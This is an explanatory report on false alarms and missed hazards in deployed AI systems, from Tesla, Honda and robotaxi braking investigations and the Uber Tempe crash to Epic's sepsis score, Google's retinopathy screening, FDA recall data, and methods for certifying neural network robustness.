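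False braking may have contributed to two later fatal crashes. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, relays reporting by the news site Electrek on two 2020 Model 3s that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Trucks hit both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its filings that a driver assistance system was engaged and that the cars were at 0 mph, but it redacted the crash descriptions and software versions as confidential. A false activation could have stopped the cars, but so could a mechanical fault or a safety function that halts the car when its driver stops responding. The crashes don't contradict NHTSA's finding of no collisions, because that investigation didn't cover the 2020 model year.

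### Emergency braking in Hondas and Volkswagens

NHTSA's investigations of automatic emergency braking (AEB) include reports of crashes. The first investigation began in February 2022 and covered 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs, about which the agency had 278 complaints (Automotive Fleet, *NHTSA Investigates 1.7 Million Hondas for Random Braking*, 2022). By April 2024, NHTSA had added newer model years, upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3 million vehicles, and received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Reports from all sources, including Honda's own files, numbered 2,876 (Carrier Management, 2024) and included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents.

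Honda suggested that some customers did not adequately understand the system and its limits. Many owners complained that dealers had been unable to reproduce the braking or had called it normal. In July 2026, Honda acknowledged in *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin for mechanics, that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration, and offered a software update that takes about 20 minutes to install. A dealer's failure to reproduce a fault is therefore weak evidence that the car has none, perhaps because a test drive seldom recreates the same light, road and traffic. The bulletin does not indicate what the software reacted to. It covers Accords only up to 2020 and CR-Vs up to 2019, whereas the investigation extends to 2022 models. Honda issued the update outside the recall process, and NHTSA's investigation appears to still be open.

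A second Honda case, with three alleged crashes, concerns the Insight and the Passport. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025 (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). A month earlier, the agency had upgraded a case on the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, a large SUV, in the same way (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024). Volkswagen also suggested that customers misunderstood the system, and its customers likewise complained that dealers had called the braking normal. The consumer site CarComplaints still listed the Honda case as pending in December 2025 and the Volkswagen case as pending, with no recall, in March 2026.

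| Vehicles under investigation | Number of vehicles | Vehicles with at least one report | Reported vehicles per 1,000 | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y (cruise control and driver assistance) | 695,000 | 3,547 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V (AEB) | about 3 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport (AEB) | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 (AEB) | 101,066 | 187 | 1.9 | 1 |

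The Teslas had the highest rate of reports but no crashes, while the Accords and CR-Vs had the lowest rate and the most crashes. If the Teslas had crashed as often per reported vehicle as the Accords and CR-Vs, they would have had about 58 crashes, so chance doesn't explain the difference. AEB may be more dangerous when it acts in error, because it is designed to brake hard. But owners may also differ in what they report. The 25,900 Tesla reports and 3,547 distinct cars suggest about seven reports per car, so Tesla owners probably reported many minor events. If Honda owners complained only after frightening events, the average Honda report would look more serious.

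### Reading a complaint count

The number of complaints depends on how often cars brake falsely, how far people drive with the system on, and how readily they report false braking. Only the complaints are public. Suppose each of the 695,000 Teslas covered 5,000 miles in 2025 with driver assistance engaged. If drivers reported every false activation, the 19 incidents reported that year would mean one per 180 million miles. If drivers reported only one in 1,000, the rate would be one per 180,000 miles, and some owners would experience a false activation within the life of the car.

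Publicity changes how often people report false braking. NHTSA had 99 complaints about the Teslas by the end of 2021 and 314 by February 16, 2022, when it opened the case. Complaints rose around the time of a Tesla recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation. By the end of the case there were 1,182, nearly three-quarters of them received after it opened. These later complaints may well be true, since publicity can prompt people to report something that did happen, but their timing is weak evidence of when cars were braking falsely. Tesla also released its updates when public attention was high, so complaints would probably have fallen afterwards even if the updates had no effect.

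The Honda figures have a similar problem. Complaints rose from 278 to 1,294 in about two years, but the second figure covers more model years and came after publicity about the first investigation. Even the counts of more serious incidents are rough. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA lists three injury incidents in its table but two in its text.

Comparing similar cars removes some of these effects. NHTSA found that the 2019 Atlas had a higher rate of reports than other Volkswagens, while its earlier evaluation found that the 2018 Atlas had a similar rate to other Volkswagens. Owners of the two model years probably drive and complain similarly, so the difference suggests that something about the 2019 version made false activations more common. The comparison doesn't show which component was responsible or what triggered the false activations, and word of mouth among owners of one model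 could still inflate its rate of reports.

### Braking for a real road user

Robotaxi companies have logs of what their software detected, which makes errors easier to trace. Zoox, which is owned by Amazon, recalled software on 258 robotaxis in March 2025 because of two crashes in April 2024. In Las Vegas, according to Zoox, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test vehicle and crossed from one side of the vehicle's lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist hit the vehicle.

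The recall concerned unexpected braking for real road users, a cyclist and a motorcyclist, and a careful driver would pay attention to either of them. The software erred in predicting what they would do or in choosing how hard to brake. Filtering out doubtful detections would not have helped, and teaching the software to ignore cyclists alongside the vehicle would be dangerous.

These events also show that unnecessary braking can contribute to a collision, although the motorcyclists' riding played a part. Zoox initially argued that the problem was too mild and rare to be a defect. It had replaced the software on all its vehicles by November 2024, four months before it filed the recall.

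### The one-second delay in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit tried to limit unnecessary braking by delaying its software's emergency response. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Prediction or action |
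|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not on the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not on the car's path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | On the car's path; emergency, but software suppresses braking |
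| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |

The sensors detected the woman crossing the road in plenty of time. But whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without them it could not determine that she was crossing, and treated her as either stationary or travelling along the next lane. For people outside a crosswalk, the software also predicted a crossing only if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians.

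When the software finally recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression, and told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Under a second rule, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would sound an alarm and slow gradually, but would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

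The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres away. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 27 metres to stop, too far to avoid hitting her. Immediate braking at that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the impact speed would have been about 35 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away, and steady braking of about 4 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time.

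The lost tracking history therefore probably mattered more than the delay. The delay still shows how a measure against false alarms can suppress the response to a real hazard. Uber accepted more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false stops, and it relied on the operator to respond to the hazards the software missed. The software did not alert her when the delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance system was also inactive because it was designed to switch off during Uber's tests.

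After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could only lessen an impact.

### Glare, smoke and closed roads

Unlike the braking problems, which consumers complained about, the Tesla investigation into poor visibility followed manufacturers' crash reports to NHTSA. It began in October 2024, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, but no consumer complaints. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) again lists no complaints. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Chakraborty (2026) in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

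Drivers notice false activations, but often nobody realises when a car has missed a hazard. Complaints will therefore mostly describe false activations, while crash reports will mostly describe missed hazards that had serious consequences. Comparing 25,900 reports with nine crashes cannot establish which error is more common or does more harm. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla said that limitations in its internal data and labels prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. NHTSA thinks this could have caused under-reporting for part of the period.

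Separate software is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the view of FSD's cameras and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to recognise such common conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

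The main problem in these crashes was missing information, although glare can also be a spurious input if it looks like an object. Making the driving software insensitive to glare would not reveal a car hidden by the glare. The system has to detect when visibility is too poor and slow down or alert the driver.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* asked Tesla for material about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla thought radar would help, but the letter doesn't reveal the document's contents. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed one visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Making an alert less prominent reduces the annoyance of false alerts but also makes real ones easier to miss.

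Robotaxis with other types of sensor also miss hazards. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out under remote guidance. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles whose software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and describes this as the only such event in Zoox's records. The company released a software update on July 15.

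Smoke, like the ankle sprain, is relevant only in some contexts. A car that stopped for every cloud of steam or exhaust would make many false stops, but smoke thick enough to hide a fire crew is a reason to slow down or stay away. There is no evidence that Zoox had made its software less sensitive to smoke in order to avoid false stops.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026. Some had driven past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. The software repeatedly failed to act on signs that were plainly relevant. It may have relied on a shortcut, giving too much weight to a map or to the usual course of the road. But it could also have failed to read the signs or misunderstood which lanes they closed,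 and the recall alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Tracing an error to its input

To show that a spurious input caused a false activation, an investigator would need the car's record of what it detected and a video showing that nothing was there. A perturbation test, which reruns the system on the recording with the suspected shadow edited out, would be stronger evidence. Manufacturers may have recordings that would allow such a test, but none of the public documents on the Tesla, Honda and Volkswagen cases includes one.

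Of these cases, the Tesla complaints about shadows most strongly suggest a spurious input, but they don't demonstrate one. Honda's bulletin confirms that software caused unwanted braking, so owners hadn't merely misunderstood the system, but the software may have reacted to a phantom object or a harmless real one, or used a badly chosen threshold. The Volkswagen comparison links the problem only to a particular model year. Real road users triggered the Zoox braking events. In the Uber crash, the most thoroughly documented case, the software made the opposite error by discarding positions that were relevant to the woman's path.

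Showing that a spurious input caused an error would still not prove that a model had learned a shortcut, because driving systems combine trained networks with sensors and hand-written rules, and any of them can be at fault. For example, a reflection might create a phantom object in the radar signal before any network processes it. In Tempe, the changing classifications may have come from a trained model, but according to the NTSB report, their consequences resulted from rules about tracking history and emergency braking. Retraining a classifier to label objects more consistently would have helped, but engineers could also fix the problem by changing the rules, as Uber did.

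In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for some of the information missing from the public cases. It requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would allow rates per mile to be calculated. For every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, it also requested the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and missed detections, and a description of any trade-offs Tesla observed. These figures could show whether the changes reduced false braking but also led to more missed hazards. Tesla's answer was due on August 12, 2026, but Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential.

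## Records of diagnostic systems in use

A driver notices immediately when a car brakes for no reason, but a hospital may learn how well its diagnostic software works only when researchers compare the software's scores with what later happened to patients. Researchers have done this over several years for a sepsis score from Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, and for Google's eye screening system. For many other products, the public evidence consists of recalls and brief reports of malfunctions.

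### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic released a model that uses the electronic health record to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

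The two sets of figures differ partly because they are based on different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the researchers considered imprecise.

Researchers also questioned the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an order predicts sepsis well, but an alert based on it gives the doctor no new information. Like the chest drain on an X-ray of a collapsed lung, the order marks patients whom doctors have already started to treat rather than those who most need an alert.

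Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the AUROC with progressively earlier cut-offs and compared Epic's model with their own simple model, which used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but not clinicians' orders.

| Scores included | AUROC, Epic's model | AUROC, model without orders |
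|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Only those before the first order that suggested suspicion of sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so the fall to 0.62 is weak evidence of shortcuts. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is better evidence, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. An earlier cut-off removes those orders, but it also leaves the model with much less of the patient's record. The model without orders fell by 0.09 from the smaller record alone, while Epic's fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model gained from clinicians' suspicions.

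It is only rough, because an early cut-off may also remove laboratory results that Epic's model used and the simpler one never had. A perturbation test, which would delete the antibiotic order from a patient's record and recalculate the score, would settle the question. Kamran and colleagues did not run one, and the model is proprietary. Reliance on clinicians' orders is therefore a likely but unproven cause of the poor results. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

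*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The model may have mistaken COVID-19 for bacterial sepsis, which would be an error caused by distribution shift. But hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

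### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. The study is one of the more realistic tests of a diagnostic model because it included nearly every adult with a score instead of a selected group.

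The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture were counted, the new version's range fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on clinicians' orders than the original did. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication administration among the new version's inputs without specifying whether this includes antibiotics.

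The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Nobody has established what triggers the false alarms. A false alarm doesn't prove that the system responded to a spurious input, since a symptom such as fever after surgery is relevant to sepsis even when the patient turns out not to have it.

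The accuracy figures also leave out some missed cases. Epic advises against using the score in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

A Google system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system was designed to reject poor photographs, and MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that it rejected more than a fifth of all the photographs it received. Nurses photographed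 dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy.

Poor light is a problem mainly because it removes information, as glare did for Tesla's cameras. A system is right to reject an image if a dark area hides part of the retina, but if the area hides nothing important, the system is reacting to an irrelevant input. The Thai figures don't distinguish the two cases. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of screening programmes, reports that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable in various studies. In another study, the AI classified 36% of images as ungradable and an ophthalmologist only 16%, so some of the AI's rejections were probably unnecessary.

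According to Beede's own account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), the procedure was changed so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip but did not make the software less sensitive to lighting.

A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of cases that threatened vision, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images. The false alarm rates were almost the same. The study was prospective and took patients from routine screening, but it excluded people with certain other eye diseases and those whose eyes could not be photographed,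 who may be the patients on whom the system is most likely to err.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the same system on a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients it had screened. The system detected 97.0% of severe or worse cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. It rated the cases it missed as moderate disease rather than as healthy eyes, so the researchers counted none of them as clinically important. A check like this could reveal a shortcut that fails in ordinary use, and the result makes a large failure of this kind unlikely for severe disease in these clinics. Google says it now licenses the model to partners in both countries.

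Other products can perform much worse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several systems for use in Indian public clinics and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. A specificity of 14% means a system flags 86 of every 100 people without the disease. The review of screening programmes also describes a system trained on retinal images from a Chinese population that raised more false alarms for Aboriginal Australians than for other Australians. The system may have learned to respond to retinal features unrelated to the disease, but differences in photograph quality or in other eye conditions could also explain the false alarms.

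### Recalls and malfunction reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and publishes their recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's database for 950 AI-enabled devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. That category would include shortcuts, faulty sensors and ordinary programming mistakes, without distinguishing among them.

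Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, medical specialty and period of clearance. Testing on patients may have exposed problems before sale, or more careful companies may both test more and build better devices.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) linked recalls to earlier reports of problems. Of the 903 devices it covered, 43 had been recalled. Twelve of the 43 had reports of use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, 11 had reports of software problems, and 10 had reports of wrong or unexpected output. Nine had reports with too little information to classify. Most of the recalled devices (29) combined software with hardware, so the fault may not have been in a trained model. For 22 of the 43, the study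 found no problem report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from the 18 European countries searched.

The FDA's problem reports are sparse as well. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 of them for AI-enabled devices between 2010 and 2023. A laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter accounted for 594 of these. Many of the glucose meter reports described users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, 73% didn't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Without a place or a date, an investigator can't check whether errors cluster at one hospital or began when it bought a new scanner.

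One report does concern a wrong diagnosis. In January 2019, the company HeartFlow analyzed a patient's heart and returned a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan revealed the error. HeartFlow attributed it to a human analyst, not the software. That may well be right, but it is the manufacturer's own conclusion, and Babic and colleagues recommend independent investigation of serious cases before anyone files a report.

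*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found lower rates of adverse events and recalls for AI-enabled devices than for other devices the FDA cleared by the same route. This may be because AI-enabled devices are safer or because their errors are harder to notice. None of these analyses identifies a spurious input as the cause of a failure, but the underlying databases contain too little detail to rule one out.

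The sepsis and retinopathy studies are also a poor guide to the wider market, because radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 cleared devices counted in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Figures like those from the Chinese tuberculosis detector show how often a radiology product raises false alarms or misses cases, but they aren't enough on their own to identify which part of the X-ray led to the errors.

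### Why wrong diagnoses leave few traces

A false alarm may send a healthy person for a test that comes back negative, and nobody will connect the test with an error in the software. A missed disease may be discovered months later at another hospital, or never. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors missed a case, the study recorded the patient as not having sepsis and counted the model's output as correct.

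Live sepsis alerts are harder still to evaluate because they can affect whether a patient counts as a sepsis case, whereas a car's braking doesn't affect whether there was an obstacle. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which help the patient qualify as a sepsis case and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. An alert can also lead to treatment so early that the patient never develops organ damage, and the alert then counts as false.

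Many outputs are also probabilities, which a single case can't prove wrong. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease that the patient doesn't have. If the device is accurate, one in five patients given that figure won't have the disease. If only 30 out of 100 such patients have it, the device's estimates are clearly wrong, but the FDA's system collects reports about individual events. The system also has no category for a device that performs worse on a new population or gives very different answers for two similar patients. A perturbation test would find the second problem.

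Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may stop looking at it. Babic and colleagues point out that these doctors would have little reason to report this as a malfunction. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* adds that staff often don't connect an adverse event with a device, or don't know how to report the event.

Failures can also be missing from research results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 retinopathy screening studies excluded ungradable images from their results. Those results don't show how the systems performed with poor light or cataracts.

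### When clinicians disagree with the software

A wrong output harms a patient only if someone acts on it. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* ranks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, high among the risks of medical AI. The systems described here provide only indirect evidence of how often automation bias occurs.

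Under the original procedure in Thailand, nurses could not overrule the software when it rejected a photograph, even though their judgement of the photograph may sometimes have been better.

Clinicians do not seem to follow sepsis alerts automatically. The rate of sepsis diagnoses did not change significantly when the four health systems switched to the new model, although a wave of needless cultures and antibiotics would probably have raised it. This is weak evidence, since the old model had already been sending alerts. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner with Epic's original model. Doctors may have ignored the alerts or already acted before they arrived. The nurses' complaints at Michigan suggest that staff notice when a system's behaviour changes suddenly, but a steady error in a small group of patients would be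 much harder to spot.

If seven out of eight flagged patients don't have sepsis, staff have good reason to discount later alerts, and they may then ignore a correct one.

Clinicians can also overrule a correct output. The Thai retina specialists missed more cases than the system did, so always deferring to the specialist would have corrected some of the system's errors but missed more cases overall. Referring every patient whom either one flagged would have missed the fewest cases but caused more false alarms.

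## How much proof or testing it would take to show insensitivity

To support a claim that a system ignores an input, a developer can build the system so that it never receives the input, prove mathematically that the input can't change the output, or run enough tests to put an upper bound on how often it does. A record with no known errors isn't enough, because many errors go unrecorded and the input may never have come up.

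### Leaving the input out

If a model calculates its answer from X alone, changing S can't change the answer as long as X stays the same. This guarantee is exact, requires no testing, and holds for every patient and every road. For example, a car without radar can't brake because of a false radar detection.

The weak point is the condition that X stays the same. Suppose a hospital removes antibiotic orders from the inputs of its sepsis model because they mostly reflect what doctors already suspect. Doctors who suspect an infection also order lactate tests. To use invented numbers, say they order antibiotics for 90% of patients they suspect are infected and lactate tests for 80%, and each for 5% of other patients. An antibiotic order then multiplies the odds that a doctor suspects infection by 18 (0.90/0.05), and a lactate order multiplies them by 16 (0.80/0.05). A model retrained without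 the antibiotic orders could use the lactate orders instead and perform almost as well.

A developer can check whether the remaining inputs still carry information about a deleted one by training a second model to predict it from them, as Müller and Berens did with the patient's sex. If the second model succeeds, the information is still there, though the main model may not use it. Failure doesn't prove the information is gone, because a better model might still succeed.

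Deleting an input also removes any useful information it carried. A car without radar avoids false radar returns but loses the real ones, which it could have used to check what its cameras detect.

### How a proof works

*Certified robustness* is a mathematical proof that a model's output cannot change within a stated range of input changes. To certify the diagnosis for one X-ray, an engineer states the range, for example that every pixel may become up to 2% lighter or darker. Software then calculates upper and lower limits on the model's scores across that range. If the lowest possible score for the current diagnosis is still above the highest possible score for any other, the diagnosis can't change. Otherwise the proof fails, although the diagnosis may still be stable.

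The simplest way to calculate the limits is *interval bound propagation*. Take a neuron with two inputs that computes

z = 2x₁ − x₂

and passes on z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let x₁ be 0.6 and x₂ be 0.3, so that z is 0.9, and suppose the system raises an alarm when z exceeds 0.5. If each input may move by up to 0.1, then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest z combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, and the highest z does the reverse:

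lowest z = 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6
highest z = 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2.

The alarm therefore stays on throughout the range. If each input may move by 0.2, the lowest z is 0.3 and the proof fails. In this case the alarm really can switch off, as it does at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5.

In a larger network, the range for each neuron becomes an input range for the next layer, and the limits grow too wide. For example, if a later neuron subtracts one copy of z from another, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that the limits can be very loose for ordinary networks but become tight if training takes them into account.

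Newer tools track how each neuron depends on the original inputs, split a difficult range into pieces, and check each piece separately. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that always finding either a proof or a counterexample is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the network. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change many votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

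radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The method works for a model of any size, but the model may have to run thousands of times per decision, which is hard in a moving car. The share p is an estimate from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. More noise increases the radius but can hide a faint lesion.

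Engineers can also build a network whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A single run then gives the certificate, because the gap between the two highest scores determines how large a change the answer can withstand. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the version for a radius of 1 classified 41.0% of the pictures correctly, but only 22.4% both correctly and with a certificate. For a radius of 0.14, the figures were 57.0% and 41.2%. These networks can certify answers at a scale that looked unrealistic a few years ago, but they lose a lot of accuracy, and a certificate hardly makes a diagnostic system safer if the system misses more disease as a result.

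A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong about an image can have a certificate for that answer.

### What verification tools can handle

An annual competition tests what the verification tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers thirteen. In both years the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an older image classifier. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the tasks closest to medicine and driving.

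| Task | Parameters | Permitted change | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them, by small amounts | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Generated camera images of a car ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | Distance and four variables for the surroundings | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 100 |
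| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Every pixel, by up to 1 to 15 brightness levels | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Slanted handwritten digits | 0.3 to 0.9 million | Slants produced by a second network | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Reworded sentences | About 4,000 | A region around the rewordings | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved every property of the largest network but none for the traffic sign classifiers, which are about a hundredth of its size. Most of the properties for the traffic sign classifiers were false, because small changes in brightness could make the classifier misread the sign. A search algorithm found these worst cases, which ordinary noise would seldom produce.

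Which property the tool proves also matters. In another task, α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one of a cut-down object detector's boxes would still identify the object after the change, and left the other six cases unresolved. These proofs rule out losing the object but not adding a false one, so a car with this detector could pass the test and still brake for an object that isn't there.

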